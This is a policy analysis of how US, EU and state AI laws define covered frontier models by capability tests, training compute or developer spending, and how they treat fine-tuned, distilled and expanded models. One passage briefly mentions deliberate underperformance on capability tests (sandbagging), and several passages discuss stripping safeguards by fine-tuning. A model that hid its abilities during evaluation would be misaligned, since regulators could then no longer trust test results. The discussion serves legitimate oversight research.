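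An explicit instruction from Congress would probably give CAISI's definition more protection in court than an agency's own interpretation of "easily modified" would have. It would also leave the hardest choices to CAISI, including which abilities to test, what score to require and whether to test models before or after fine-tuning. That is a lot to ask of a small center without a permanent leader. ABC News also reported concerns about CAISI's independence because its staff were reporting to the White House.

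### How the June 2026 order selects models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

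The order therefore selects models by their ability in one field. It does not mention training compute, the developer's size or what others could modify a model to do. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify under the order's text.

Participation under the order is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the government's later use of export controls against Anthropic's models made the program voluntary "in name only".

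The order does not specify whether testers should modify a model before scoring it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which suggests the government mainly wants to test what the public will get. According to Nolan, the framework that followed in August reportedly covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

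If these accounts are right, the framework leaves out the models that other people can most easily adapt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that voluntary cooperation before release was never the right tool for Chinese open models, and that restrictions on their use were a separate negotiation. That is a reasonable defense of leaving out foreign models, but it does not explain why the framework omits American ones. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

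The framework also undermines the claim that measured tests give developers notice, because a developer can ask about a particular model but cannot look up the threshold when planning one. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House said it had met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. In the autumn, the White House declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project despite an earlier agreement to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

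Publishing the questions in a hacking test could help attackers and let companies train their models to do well or badly on them. But keeping the test secret makes errors harder to catch, especially since the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances act as outside assessors. This would provide an independent check without making the tests public, though developers would still have no published threshold.

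### What a low score leaves open

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model could be adapted to do, so a model that scores below a danger threshold may still exceed it after adaptation. A rule based on test scores is therefore more likely to miss dangerous models than to cover harmless ones, provided the tests measure the right abilities.

One reply is to set the legal threshold lower, to allow for later improvement. If a score of 70 would be dangerous and adaptation typically adds 15 points, the law could cover models that score 55 or higher. Someone would still have to estimate those 15 points, which is the kind of prediction that testing was supposed to avoid. Too large an allowance would also bring harmless models back under the law. But a regulator could make one estimate for a whole class of models, which would be easier for companies to follow than a separate forecast for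 each.

Regulators can also narrow the gap with better testing. They can switch off safeguards, try harder to draw out a model's abilities and, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, watch for developers who deliberately make their models underperform. If testers also fine-tune the model, they measure part of its latent capability, and the two approaches begin to merge.

A third reply is to test again after release. This works reasonably well for closed models, whose developers can still restrict access. For open models, NTIA itself warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model had been released. NTIA's main safeguard was to watch closed models for early warnings, but this fails if an open model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, or if nobody tested the closed models for it.

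### Whether each release can excuse the next

The baseline for marginal risk rises whenever someone releases a better open model. Suppose a law covers a new open model only if it scores at least five points higher than existing ones on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases, each four points better than the last, would raise the best freely available score by 40 points without the law applying to any of them. Each developer could truthfully argue that its own model had added little. Releases abroad raise the baseline too, even if the country applying the law can't regulate the companies behind them.

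The EU's baseline has a related problem, because it rises with the best model. If the best score rises from 60 one year to 80 the next, a closed model that scores 62 may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, although it is as dangerous as before. If its developer then relaxed its safeguards, people would gain access to an ability that had never been freely available. For now, the fixed compute presumption limits this effect, but Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

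NTIA anticipated part of the objection, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another unsafe open model, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the third condition in NTIA's definition, under which a model that only equals existing open ones adds no marginal risk.

Supporters can also reply that the rising baseline reflects a real limit on regulation, since blocking a model prevents little harm once an equally capable one is available. But two models with the same score may not be equally useful to an attacker. If one is much cheaper to run, an attacker can afford many more attempts with it. A fair comparison should therefore include cost and ease of use as well as the best score.

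Another solution is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the tools available on a certain date. Small improvements would then add up until they crossed the threshold. NTIA's example grid already works somewhat like this, because it tracks what a person with a given education can do with AI, regardless of which release made it possible. But a rule with a fixed baseline would eventually cover most new models, and the regulated class would no longer be small.

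A law could use both baselines for different decisions. The government would use the fixed one to judge when AI had made a danger serious enough to act on, and the moving one to judge whether restricting a particular model would still help. If a restriction would not help, the government could turn to other measures, such as the controls on weapon materials in NTIA's grid.

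## The case for regulating by training compute

A compute threshold is easier to apply than a capability test because a developer only has to add up the operations it used in training and compare the total with a number in the law. President Biden's order introduced the idea in 2023, and the European Union and three US states have since put such thresholds into legislation.

### Why lawmakers count operations

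*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article by Matteo Pistillo and others, treats training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model might be. Developers have to budget for compute, so they know roughly how much a model will need before training starts, and auditors can check the figure afterwards. The largest training runs also cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the need for a special exemption. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the EU's AI Act makes use of this advance knowledge by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends.

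The count is only useful because it is correlated with ability. As training compute grows, a language model's error in predicting text, called its loss, falls in a regular way that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Pistillo and Villalobos use a simple version, in which C is training compute:

loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

Under this formula, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 29 percent. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and accuracy rose well above chance only once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but a regulator may care about that kind of score, since a weapon either works or doesn't. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to a model's general ability, but it doesn't reliably predict when a particular skill will appear.

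Developers and researchers also have no agreed standard for counting training compute. Published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general knowledge. They leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. A law therefore has to specify which operations count, and that choice largely determines how it treats adapted models.

### The base that others adapt

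Supporters can also argue that compute tracks latent capability better than any single test. A test measures one skill, and the result depends on how hard the testers tried. Training compute measures the broad ability that everyone who adapts the model starts with. A developer can make a model underperform on a test, but it would have to falsify its records to hide a training run.

The cost of adding general ability supports this argument. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and research that Pistillo and Villalobos cite suggests that it rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. They take a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that is statistically reliable. Their formula gives the compute needed for it, as a multiple of the original:

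0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is 14.4 percent more training. They estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, so even this small general improvement would cost some $14 million. A group with a few thousand dollars can't afford that, so its adapted model will have roughly the same general ability as the original.

Dangerous skills can be narrow, however. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a language model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. Evo 2 regained some of what its developers had withheld after very little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with little compute is unlikely to make a weak model strong at everything, but it may make a moderately strong one much better at a particular task. Training compute indicates how much capability an adapter starts with, but not which dangerous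 skills would be easy to add. A test aimed at one of those skills would be more informative about it.

Training compute is also a poor measure of risk for specialized models, which can be dangerous in one field after comparatively little training. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but the three state laws don't. They cover only "foundation models", which must have been trained on a broad data set and designed for general use, so they probably wouldn't cover Evo 2 however much compute its developers had used.

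### What the current thresholds count

California's SB 53 set the pattern for the American laws in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. Developers use it to train models that reason at length before answering.

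New York copied the wording in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois copied it in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that it kept the 10^26 figure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, uses nearly the same definition.

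In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a lower threshold, calling on Congress to require independent testing for models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Coverage such as Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) focuses on when the government could block a model and gives no compute figure, so the June number is the best guide to what the draft would cover.

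| Law or proposal | Threshold | Status, December 2026 | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Inference compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, which a developer can rebut | In force | Counts if done before deployment | No specific rule | Does not count |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Counts | No specific rule | Does not count |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Counts | Amendment removed the rule | Does not count |
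| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Counts | No specific rule | Does not count |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | House bill | Counts | No specific rule | Does not count |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 in the June framework | Circulating in Congress | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The EU's rule on fine-tuning comes from a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act. The recital counts the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other methods meant to make a model more capable "prior to deployment". A developer that kept training a model after release might argue that the later computation doesn't count. The American texts are clearer on this point because they include any subsequent fine-tuning.

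Some computation used to produce answers counts if it happens during training. The American totals presumably include the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, because those are part of the training process. The EU's total includes the computation used to write synthetic training data. None of the four American texts includes the computation used to run the finished model for users.

The FRONTIER Act also has a drafting problem. Where the state laws refer to other "material modifications", the bill refers to any other "substantial modification". It defines that term elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so the definition makes little sense as part of a compute total. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but Congress could easily fix the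 wording before the bill passes.

### How New York dropped distilled models

New York's legislature originally tried to cover distillation. The RAISE Act, as it passed in 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. According to Alston & Bird, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The act would therefore have covered some models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations because they got their abilities from a frontier model.

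The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million minimum, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's.

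Matching definitions make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. But the distillation clause was already fairly specific, since it named a technique and a cost. Its main weakness was probably enforcement. A company that had secretly trained on a rival's outputs would have little reason to admit it, and an inspector could not tell from the size of the training run. The clause would have been easier to apply to a company distilling its own model, because the same records would show both the original training and the distillation.

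### Two adapted models under two laws

Suppose a large company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A start-up fine-tunes it on chemistry, using 10^23 operations. The start-up then uses the fine-tuned model to generate a large set of worked answers, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations, and trains a much smaller model on them with another 9 × 10^24. The small model is nearly as good at chemistry as the fine-tuned one.

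In California, the specialist counts as a frontier model because its total training compute includes the original training run. The start-up is probably not a "frontier developer", though. The law reserves that term for someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the start-up used less than a thousandth of what the original developer did. The more natural reading counts only what the start-up itself used, though a regulator could argue that the original run counts too. On the natural reading, the specialist is a frontier model, but nobody new has to comply with the law. If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning, it would have had to consider whether the result was a new or substantially modified model that needed its own public report.

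The small model doesn't meet California's definition. It took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, including those used to write the answers, which is roughly a ninth of the threshold. The 1.2 × 10^26 operations used for the original model don't count, because the start-up trained a separate set of weights instead of modifying the old ones. New York's original clause would have covered the small model, since its training would have cost about $9 million at Pistillo and Villalobos's rate. But the duties in that version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so the clause would have mattered if the large company had distilled its own model, but much less when a start-up did so.

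The EU's Act would presume that the specialist has high-impact capabilities, because its cumulative compute is twelve times the threshold. The Commission's separate rule for those who modify models would then determine whether the start-up takes on a provider's duties. The small model is a closer case. Its own training run falls just below 10^25 operations, but the specialist's answers are arguably synthetic data. If so, the operations used to write them also count, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. The start-up could try to rebut it by showing that the model is far less capable than the leading ones, which might well be true outside chemistry. The presumption would not arise if the whole distillation had used half as much compute.

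### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Distillation is one of several techniques that worry people who support compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could build a capable model without exceeding the threshold. They wrote while Biden's order was still in force, and later laws have dealt with part of the problem.

A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^25, and argue that neither stage exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Biden's order didn't specify whether to add the two. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold, so it would not have covered this model. The state laws passed since then add all the stages together, so they cover such a model if one developer does all the training.

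Pistillo and Villalobos were reluctant to count every operation because there are so many modified models, and most of the changes are minor. Hugging Face, the model repository, hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The two researchers proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one round or several. Their formula gives 14.4 percent, which they rounded up. In the example, the extra training is about 22 percent, so it would count. Counting everything is simpler, and it needn't burden hobbyists as long as their duties depend on the compute they used themselves.

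**Model reuse** includes distillation and two methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", trained systems demonstrate a task to a new one, which may then surpass them. "Reincarnation" uses earlier systems to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten.

The evidence for that figure is mixed. In one of the cited experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. In another, researchers distilled a model from Llama 2 with 50 times less compute. Some of the other examples concern the size of the distilled model, not the compute used to train it. A cautious regulator could reasonably allow for a factor of ten, but it is not a reliable estimate for any given model.

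They suggest two remedies. A law could cover a reused model if the model it learned from exceeded the threshold, which is close to what New York first enacted. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They also warn that a company could train a large "incognito" model, never release it, and sell only a distilled copy. California's law partly guards against this, because training a frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The company would still have obligations for the hidden model, but not for the copy it sold.

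**Model expansion.** A developer can add new, untrained parameters to an existing model and then train the larger version. Experiments have found that this saves roughly 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch. Adding up the compute from every stage therefore only partly solves the problem. If expansion saves 50 percent, a model with a cumulative total of 6 × 10^25 operations could match one that took 1.2 × 10^26, but the state laws would cover only the second. Both exceed the EU's lower threshold, but the same problem arises there with smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings.

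The gap created by **more inference compute** is the hardest to close, because it requires no additional training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can substitute for about 100 times as much training. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, but they continue further in mathematics and coding. This exception matters for hacking, because writing software exploits is a form of coding.

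This approach adds a cost to every answer, which limits how far a company can take it. A company with millions of users may find it cheaper to train a better model. An attacker who needs only one working exploit may be willing to pay more per answer.

Lawmakers could try to convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend. Under their proposal, a model would cross a threshold if the training equivalent of its extra inference, added to its actual training compute, exceeded the limit. This would give up much of the appeal of compute thresholds. A developer knows how much compute it used for training, but users decide how long to run a model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't even observe this. The conversion rate between training and inference also differs from task to task.

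Two later papers find the same gap in existing law. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's revoked order addresses inference. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubts that the EU's wording captures what makes reasoning models capable, unless regulators stretch the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". The state laws do better because they count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, though they still leave out the compute it later uses for reasoning.

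Scaffolding raises the same difficulty, because connecting a model to tools takes no training compute. However, according to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 1047 defined "post-training modification", without reference to compute, to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

### Whether 10^26 covers too many models or too few

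At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 known models trained with more than 10^25 operations and none with more than 10^26. Grok 3 became the first to pass 10^26 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, which implies growth of nearly 90 percent a year from 2027.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it will soon fail. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, within four years the leading models would use hundreds of times more compute than a model that only just crosses 10^26. If the threshold instead marks a level of ability that is dangerous in itself, regulators would need to look at every model above it, even if there were 200, and the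 growing count would be a reason to hire more staff rather than to raise the threshold.

Better training methods create the opposite problem. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that new designs let developers build sophisticated models with less compute, which makes the thresholds less relevant to what regulators want to achieve. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that improved algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If so, the compute needed for a given level of ability after t months is:

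C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/9)

About 38 months have passed since Biden's order. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take about 5 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The nine-month figure is an average from past progress and may not hold for any particular skill, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for 10^26 operations to correspond to the same level of ability today as in 2023.

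A legislature that wants to cover only the leading models should therefore raise the compute threshold over time, while one that wants to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger should lower it. California's legislature seems to have chosen the first aim. It asked officials to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", but acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

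The same problem is worse for proposed treaties, because countries would have to find anyone who broke the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, review eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI, some of which set a compute threshold. They conclude that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, but would eventually be unable to find hidden facilities. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a facility of that size could complete 10^25 operations in about a month. A treaty with a limit much below 10^25 operations would have to rely heavily on informants and sales records.

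A treaty could also set a separate limit on compute used after initial training. Suppose it banned training runs above 10^25 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^24. Someone who downloaded a model just under the first limit could then legally add only about a tenth more compute, and inspectors would need to measure only what that person had used. A national law could do the same, which would avoid California's uncertainty about whether a start-up that further trains another company's model must count that company's operations as its own.

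### Using compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that the measure is rough. They would use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests to decide what to do about them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and including a way to update it. In comments on a draft report for California, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called compute "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said 10^26 operations was an acceptable starting point but might miss some powerful models.

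Using the threshold as a first filter is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. If crossing it only means running some tests, the developer of a harmless model loses only a little time and money. The reply is much weaker for dangerous models that the threshold misses, because they never reach the second stage, where testing could correct the mistake. The threshold should therefore be low, with light duties at first and heavier ones for models that do well on dangerous tasks. Anthropic's figure of 10^25 suits this purpose better than 10^26, though a well-distilled model could fall below either.

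The EU's system is the closest to a real filter, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The state laws allow neither. Their definitions depend on compute alone, so a test result cannot change whether a model is covered. Once a state law covers large developers, it requires them to run tests and report on them.

The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament, but only the legislature can change California's definitions. California's Department of Technology must review those definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance if the law applied to them, and whether outsiders could check. Both considerations favor continuing to use training compute.

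Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking advances in algorithms into account, but could only raise it. Advances in algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make dangerous abilities achievable with less compute. Lowering it to cover more models would require a new act of Congress.

An early draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the compute figure set a level of ability, the rule would have continued to work as training methods improved, and it would have included well-distilled models. It would also have required developers to predict benchmark scores before training, and the legislature replaced it with thresholds for operations and dollars.

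## The case for regulating companies and those who modify models

A start-up that fine-tunes a large company's published model may make it more dangerous without taking on any duties under California's SB 53, because the start-up itself used too little computing power. Some researchers would address changes made after training by focusing rules more on who makes or alters models than on the models themselves. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the largest developers as organizations. Williams and colleagues consider when downstream developers, who modify someone else's model, should have duties of their own.

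### Regulating the largest developers

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based law. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on work toward models with broad, human-like abilities would count. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

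Supporters of regulating companies argue that a model's training no longer determines what an AI system can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before answering and performs better when it has more time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A developer can also run dozens of small models together as one system. A threshold that applies to each model separately would not cover such a system, however capable it was.

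A company's models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful autonomous agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each alone might reveal little, but someone who connected them could have a serious weapon-making tool. Other risks come from a company's conduct rather than a model's properties. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such theft.

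Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. US law already regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, partly because their products change quickly. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug company can rarely make pills more dangerous after shipping them.

An entity-based law would also avoid having to define a "new" model. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, it must specify whether a small fine-tuning run or a better scaffold creates one. Under an entity-based law, a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report any major decision likely to increase those abilities substantially, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Because the law would apply before anyone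 found a dangerous ability, companies would have less reason to avoid looking for one.

This solves a drafting problem, but the two authors acknowledge that the company would still have to work out which modifications to test for and how to measure the results. Spending is also only loosely related to danger. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, a company with few other expenses could complete nine in a year without reaching $1 billion. A firm that made only biological models could spend far less than that.

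Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid as a possible intermediate step. A law could cover any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold and regulate the company's activities as a whole. State laws in California, New York and Illinois already combine a compute threshold with duties on the company.

A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. The two authors reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among the five to ten US firms at the frontier.

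### When a modifier should have duties

Williams and colleagues set two conditions for regulating a downstream developer. First, the developer must have raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or be sufficiently likely to have done so. Second, regulating that developer as well as the original one must meaningfully reduce the risk. A rule that only careful people obeyed could easily fail the second condition.

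One of the three approaches they compare is for a government to regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them register or test their models. This would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification, but it would also cover many small firms, some of which know too little about the original model to judge the risk.

A government could instead make the original developer prepare for modifications. The developer might test fine-tuned versions, vet customers, block fine-tuning on weapons data or leave a safety margin for later improvements. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but might lead developers to prohibit useful changes. A company could also get around the law by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent was barred from doing.

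The lightest approach relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. It needs few new rules, but a victim would have to prove that a particular developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and making any rules for original developers cover modifications. They say governments should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate modifiers if enough harm still occurs. Verified cases are "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to trace harm to a modification. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable for fake images but much less so for biological weapons, because the first confirmed case could be a catastrophe.

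If regulation of modifiers does become necessary, they suggest deciding whom to cover with three questions:

1. Did the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier is exempt.
2. Did the modifier knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way? If so, the modifier is covered.
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier is covered.

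For the last question, a regulator could look for a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The compute threshold might initially be 10 percent of the one for original models, or 10^25 operations under the American state laws. People covered by the test would have to register, then show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

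The question about safeguards is the most useful of the three because it depends on what someone did to the model rather than how much computing it took. It also excludes a hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it on clinical notes. The question about other reasons for concern is nearly as vague as "easily modified", but it is easier to answer because the modifier can test a finished model, while the original developer has to predict what other people will make from theirs.

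The weakness is that people who modify a model have duties only if the law covers the original model. If the law did not cover the genome model Evo 2, for example, someone who retrained it on human viruses would have no duties either. Williams and colleagues accept this because they want to reinforce existing rules without extending them to more models, though they acknowledge that someone could make even a less advanced model dangerous.

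### Altered drugs and aircraft

Other industries have long regulated changes to approved products. To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company must show that the drug has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as the original. In the EU and Britain, a manufacturer can make minor changes to an approved medicine after notifying the regulator, but needs approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

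Aviation has a similar system. Anyone who wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. If the redesign is extensive enough, regulators may treat the result as a new aircraft. Williams and colleagues conclude that small changes to AI models should likewise need little or no review, and that testers should examine the complete modified model.

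The comparison with drug and aircraft regulation works best for companies that sell modified models openly. Drug and aircraft regulators have already approved the original product, whereas most AI laws don't require approval of the original model. Nobody can recall every copy of an altered model file the way an inspector can ground an altered aircraft.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but does not specify when a modifier becomes one. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) interprets this to require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it uses the compute spent on the modification:

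C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed number applies: a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

The chemistry start-up used 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. The threshold is 4 × 10^25 operations, 400 times as many, so the start-up does not meet the criterion, even if its fine-tuning also removed every refusal. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, it spent about $100,000 on compute and would have had to spend over $40 million to cross the threshold.

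If the start-up had used the same 10^23 operations to modify a small general-purpose model trained with 2.4 × 10^23, it would have passed the threshold of 8 × 10^22 and become a provider. The rule can therefore cover a change to a weak model but exempt a change to a powerful one that uses the same amount of compute. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. An earlier draft used a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

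The fixed fallback has another odd result. A firm that used 10^25 operations to modify the large model would be below the threshold if it knew the original total, but above it if the total was secret and impossible to estimate.

When a modification to an ordinary model crosses the threshold, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. When the model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk, and must notify the European Commission.

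The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make someone a provider, and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Officials could therefore try to cover a dangerous modification that used little compute by arguing that it significantly changed the model's systemic risk, though a modifier who had relied on the one-third figure would have reason to object.

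Lowering the threshold would do little to solve this. The 15 percent threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for counting fine-tuning would be 1.8 × 10^25 operations in the example, still 180 times what the start-up used. A law meant to cover the removal of safeguards needs a test for that act, such as the one Williams and colleagues suggest.

Original providers have broader responsibilities. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, apparently including distillation. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies new duties for large modifications by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should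 take smaller, foreseeable modifications into account.

### How SB 1047 treated modified models

California's SB 1047 put this responsibility on the original developer more directly. The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned copy became a new covered model only if fine-tuning it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is close to the EU's for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the EU's threshold rises with the original's training compute, so for a model trained with 10^27 operations it would be about eleven times California's.

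Below that level, the bill created a category of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies changed without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not release the model if that risk remained. The developer's safety plan also had to describe how it would test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

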